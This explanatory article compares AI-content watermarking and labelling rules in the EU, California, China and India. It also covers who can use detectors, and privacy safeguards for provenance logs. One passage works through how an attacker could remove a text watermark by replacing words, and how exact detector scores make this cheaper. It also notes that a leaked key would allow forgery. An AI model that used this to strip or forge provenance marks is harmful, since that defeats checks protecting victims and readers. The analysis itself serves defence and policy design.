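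A 2025 amendment also covers content made without AI. According to AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)*, large platforms must detect and disclose provenance data, and manufacturers of cameras, phones and recorders must embed a hidden disclosure by default, with penalties of $5,000 per violation. The device rule applies to products made for sale from 2028. A California Senate committee described its purpose as starting "a paper trail of authenticity". The rule is the closest equivalent in these laws to the printer dots, because it marks the output of people who have never used AI. However, legislators debated it openly, and it requires the maker, the model and the time, but not a serial number.

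China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, require visible labels on much AI content and hidden labels in file metadata. The hidden label must contain the provider's name or code and a number for the content. The measures also encourage watermarks. Separate rules from 2023 require providers to verify their users' real identities. If a provider stores the content number with the user's account, officials can use it to trace a file to a verified person, even though the file doesn't name the user. Users may ask for content without the visible label, but the provider must then record who received it and keep that record for at least six months.

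India amended its rules for online services in February 2026. Services that generate synthetic pictures, video or audio must label them prominently and, where technically feasible, embed permanent metadata or a similar mark with a unique identifier. The rules describe the identifier as a way to identify the service's computer system, so it need not identify the user. Services must also warn users that, where the law allows, a victim may learn who made unlawful content. Neither the European nor the Californian marking law gives victims this way to find the person responsible.

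| Place | What the hidden mark must carry | Is an identifying mark required? |
|---|---|---|
| EU | That AI made or changed the content | No, and the Commission advises against using data about the creator |
| California, as of August 2026 | Provider, system and version, time, unique identifier | An identifier is, the user's name is not |
| China | AI origin, provider's name or code, content number | A content number is, the user's name is not |
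| India | Unique identifier that points to the service | An identifier is, where feasible, but it need not point to a user |

None of the four requires the user's name in the mark, and only China's rules come close to guaranteeing that a log can be traced to a real person.

### Who can use the detectors now

Anthropic's file checker is open to everyone, but its text detector is still restricted to approved groups. These also include selected businesses that must check marks on their own output.

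Anyone can ask Google's Gemini app whether a picture carries SynthID, which is how the MarkNull team tested its attacks. In 2025 Google also announced a portal, SynthID Detector, which it opened first to journalists, researchers and other early testers. Google has published the software behind its text method, but people who run it must supply their own key, so they can't use it to detect Gemini's text.

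OpenAI combines C2PA metadata with Google DeepMind's SynthID watermark, according to the law firm Bristows. Any C2PA program can read the metadata in an intact file, but checking a screenshot requires a SynthID detector. As a signatory, OpenAI must give the public a free detector for pictures but may restrict its detector for free-form text to verified experts.

Google is unusually important under these arrangements because it designed the methods behind its own marks, OpenAI's image watermark and, in modified form, Claude's text watermark. Anthropic holds its own key, so Google can't read Claude's mark, but a weakness in the shared design could affect all three companies.

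Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, calls the result "Machine-Only Transparency", because someone who receives a marked picture in a group chat learns nothing from the mark. This is a fair criticism of hidden marks on their own, but it is weaker for pictures, which platforms could check and label automatically, than for text, which most readers can't get checked even if they ask.

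### The price of an open detector

Claude's text detector is secret partly because of its design. The same key that steers Claude's choice of words also tests for the mark, so Anthropic can't publish a working detector without publishing the key. Anyone who had the key could forge the watermark as well as find it. C2PA avoids this by using separate keys for signing and verifying, so only the signer can sign but anyone can verify. The Commission would ideally like detectors to run on people's own devices. That works for C2PA, but with a watermark like Claude's it would expose the key.

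The alternative is an online service that keeps the key and answers queries, but even this helps attackers. Under the simplified watermark used earlier, a 400-word text with 240 hits must lose 11 to fall below a threshold of z = 3, which is 230 hits. Each replaced word disturbs about five checks and removes half a hit on average, so an attacker who edits blindly needs about 22 replacements and won't know when to stop. An attacker who can see the exact score after each edit can undo those that don't help, and so needs about a dozen attempts and keeps only six or seven of them.

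A detector that gives only a yes or no reveals less to an attacker, and a limit on queries slows the attacker further. Companies can also refuse to test dozens of near-identical versions of a text, but to do so they must keep a record of what people submit, which conflicts with deleting it at once.

A closed detector avoids most of this but creates a different unfairness. The Code's list of expert users includes schools, the police and the media, but not a student whom a school accuses. The student therefore can't test the essay and discover, for example, that the result depended on two pasted paragraphs or that a second test of the full essay comes out negative. A school could solve this by giving the student the signed result, the exact text it tested and an independent retest.

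The Code's restriction on text detectors is meant to last only until better methods are available. It exists because the detectors are unreliable, so companies that improve theirs will lose their best excuse for keeping them closed.

### Five safeguards

The strongest safeguard is for a company to leave user identifiers out of its marks by default, because no court, hacker or new owner can extract information that a mark doesn't contain. The Commission's guidelines support this, and Anthropic does it for Claude's text. But the SynthID-Image paper lists users among the things that a payload might usefully distinguish, and the victim of a fake nude has reason to want its maker traced. Still, Europol extended printer tracing from banknotes to other documents, which favours leaving the identifier out.

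If companies published the payload of a mark, people could judge the mark without reverse-engineering it. EFF has in effect asked for this since its records request of 2005. The Code partly provides for it by requiring signatories to include in detection results any additional information held in a watermark or its metadata. Microsoft has signed, so on a plain reading its detector should show the number hidden in a Paint picture. But companies may show the public less detail than experts, and people can't tell from the number alone whether a log exists. Requiring companies to also publish what they store with each number would solve the second problem.

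If the police needed a warrant to see the log, a judge would have to approve their request first. Printer records had no such protection, as EFF complained. The Code requires signatories to give law enforcement free and unlimited use of detectors without a warrant. That is reasonable for a zero-bit mark, which contains no information about the user. The log is more sensitive, and American investigators can generally get a customer's name and billing details from an online service with a subpoena, which no judge has to approve in advance. Police usually object to warrants because of the delay, so a rule could allow urgent requests when somebody's life is in danger, with a judge's review afterwards.

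Deletion dates limit the damage if the other protections fail. The Code supports them for logs kept for detection, while China's measures set a minimum period for some records instead of a maximum. A court can also override a promise to delete. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, because the New York Times and other publishers wanted it as evidence in a copyright case. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, and the duty to keep new data ended that September. Because a court can't bring back data that has already been deleted, a short retention period protects users better than a long one, though it also gives victims less time to ask for a trace.

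The other safeguards depend on independent audit, because nobody can tell from a mark whether a company has deleted its logs. Audit is also the weakest part of the Code. Signatories may bring in outside experts but don't have to, and until common benchmarks exist they can test their marks against their own benchmarks. Regulators can ask for the documents and for access to the systems. By comparison, a company that wants a licence to make microstamping parts in California must send samples to a certified laboratory. An auditor can measure false matches without the AI company's keys, which the company could reasonably object to handing over. If the auditor submits 30,000 texts that people wrote before Claude existed and the detector flags none, the false-match rate is very probably below one in 10,000. To check what the company stores and for how long, the auditor would have to inspect its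 servers.
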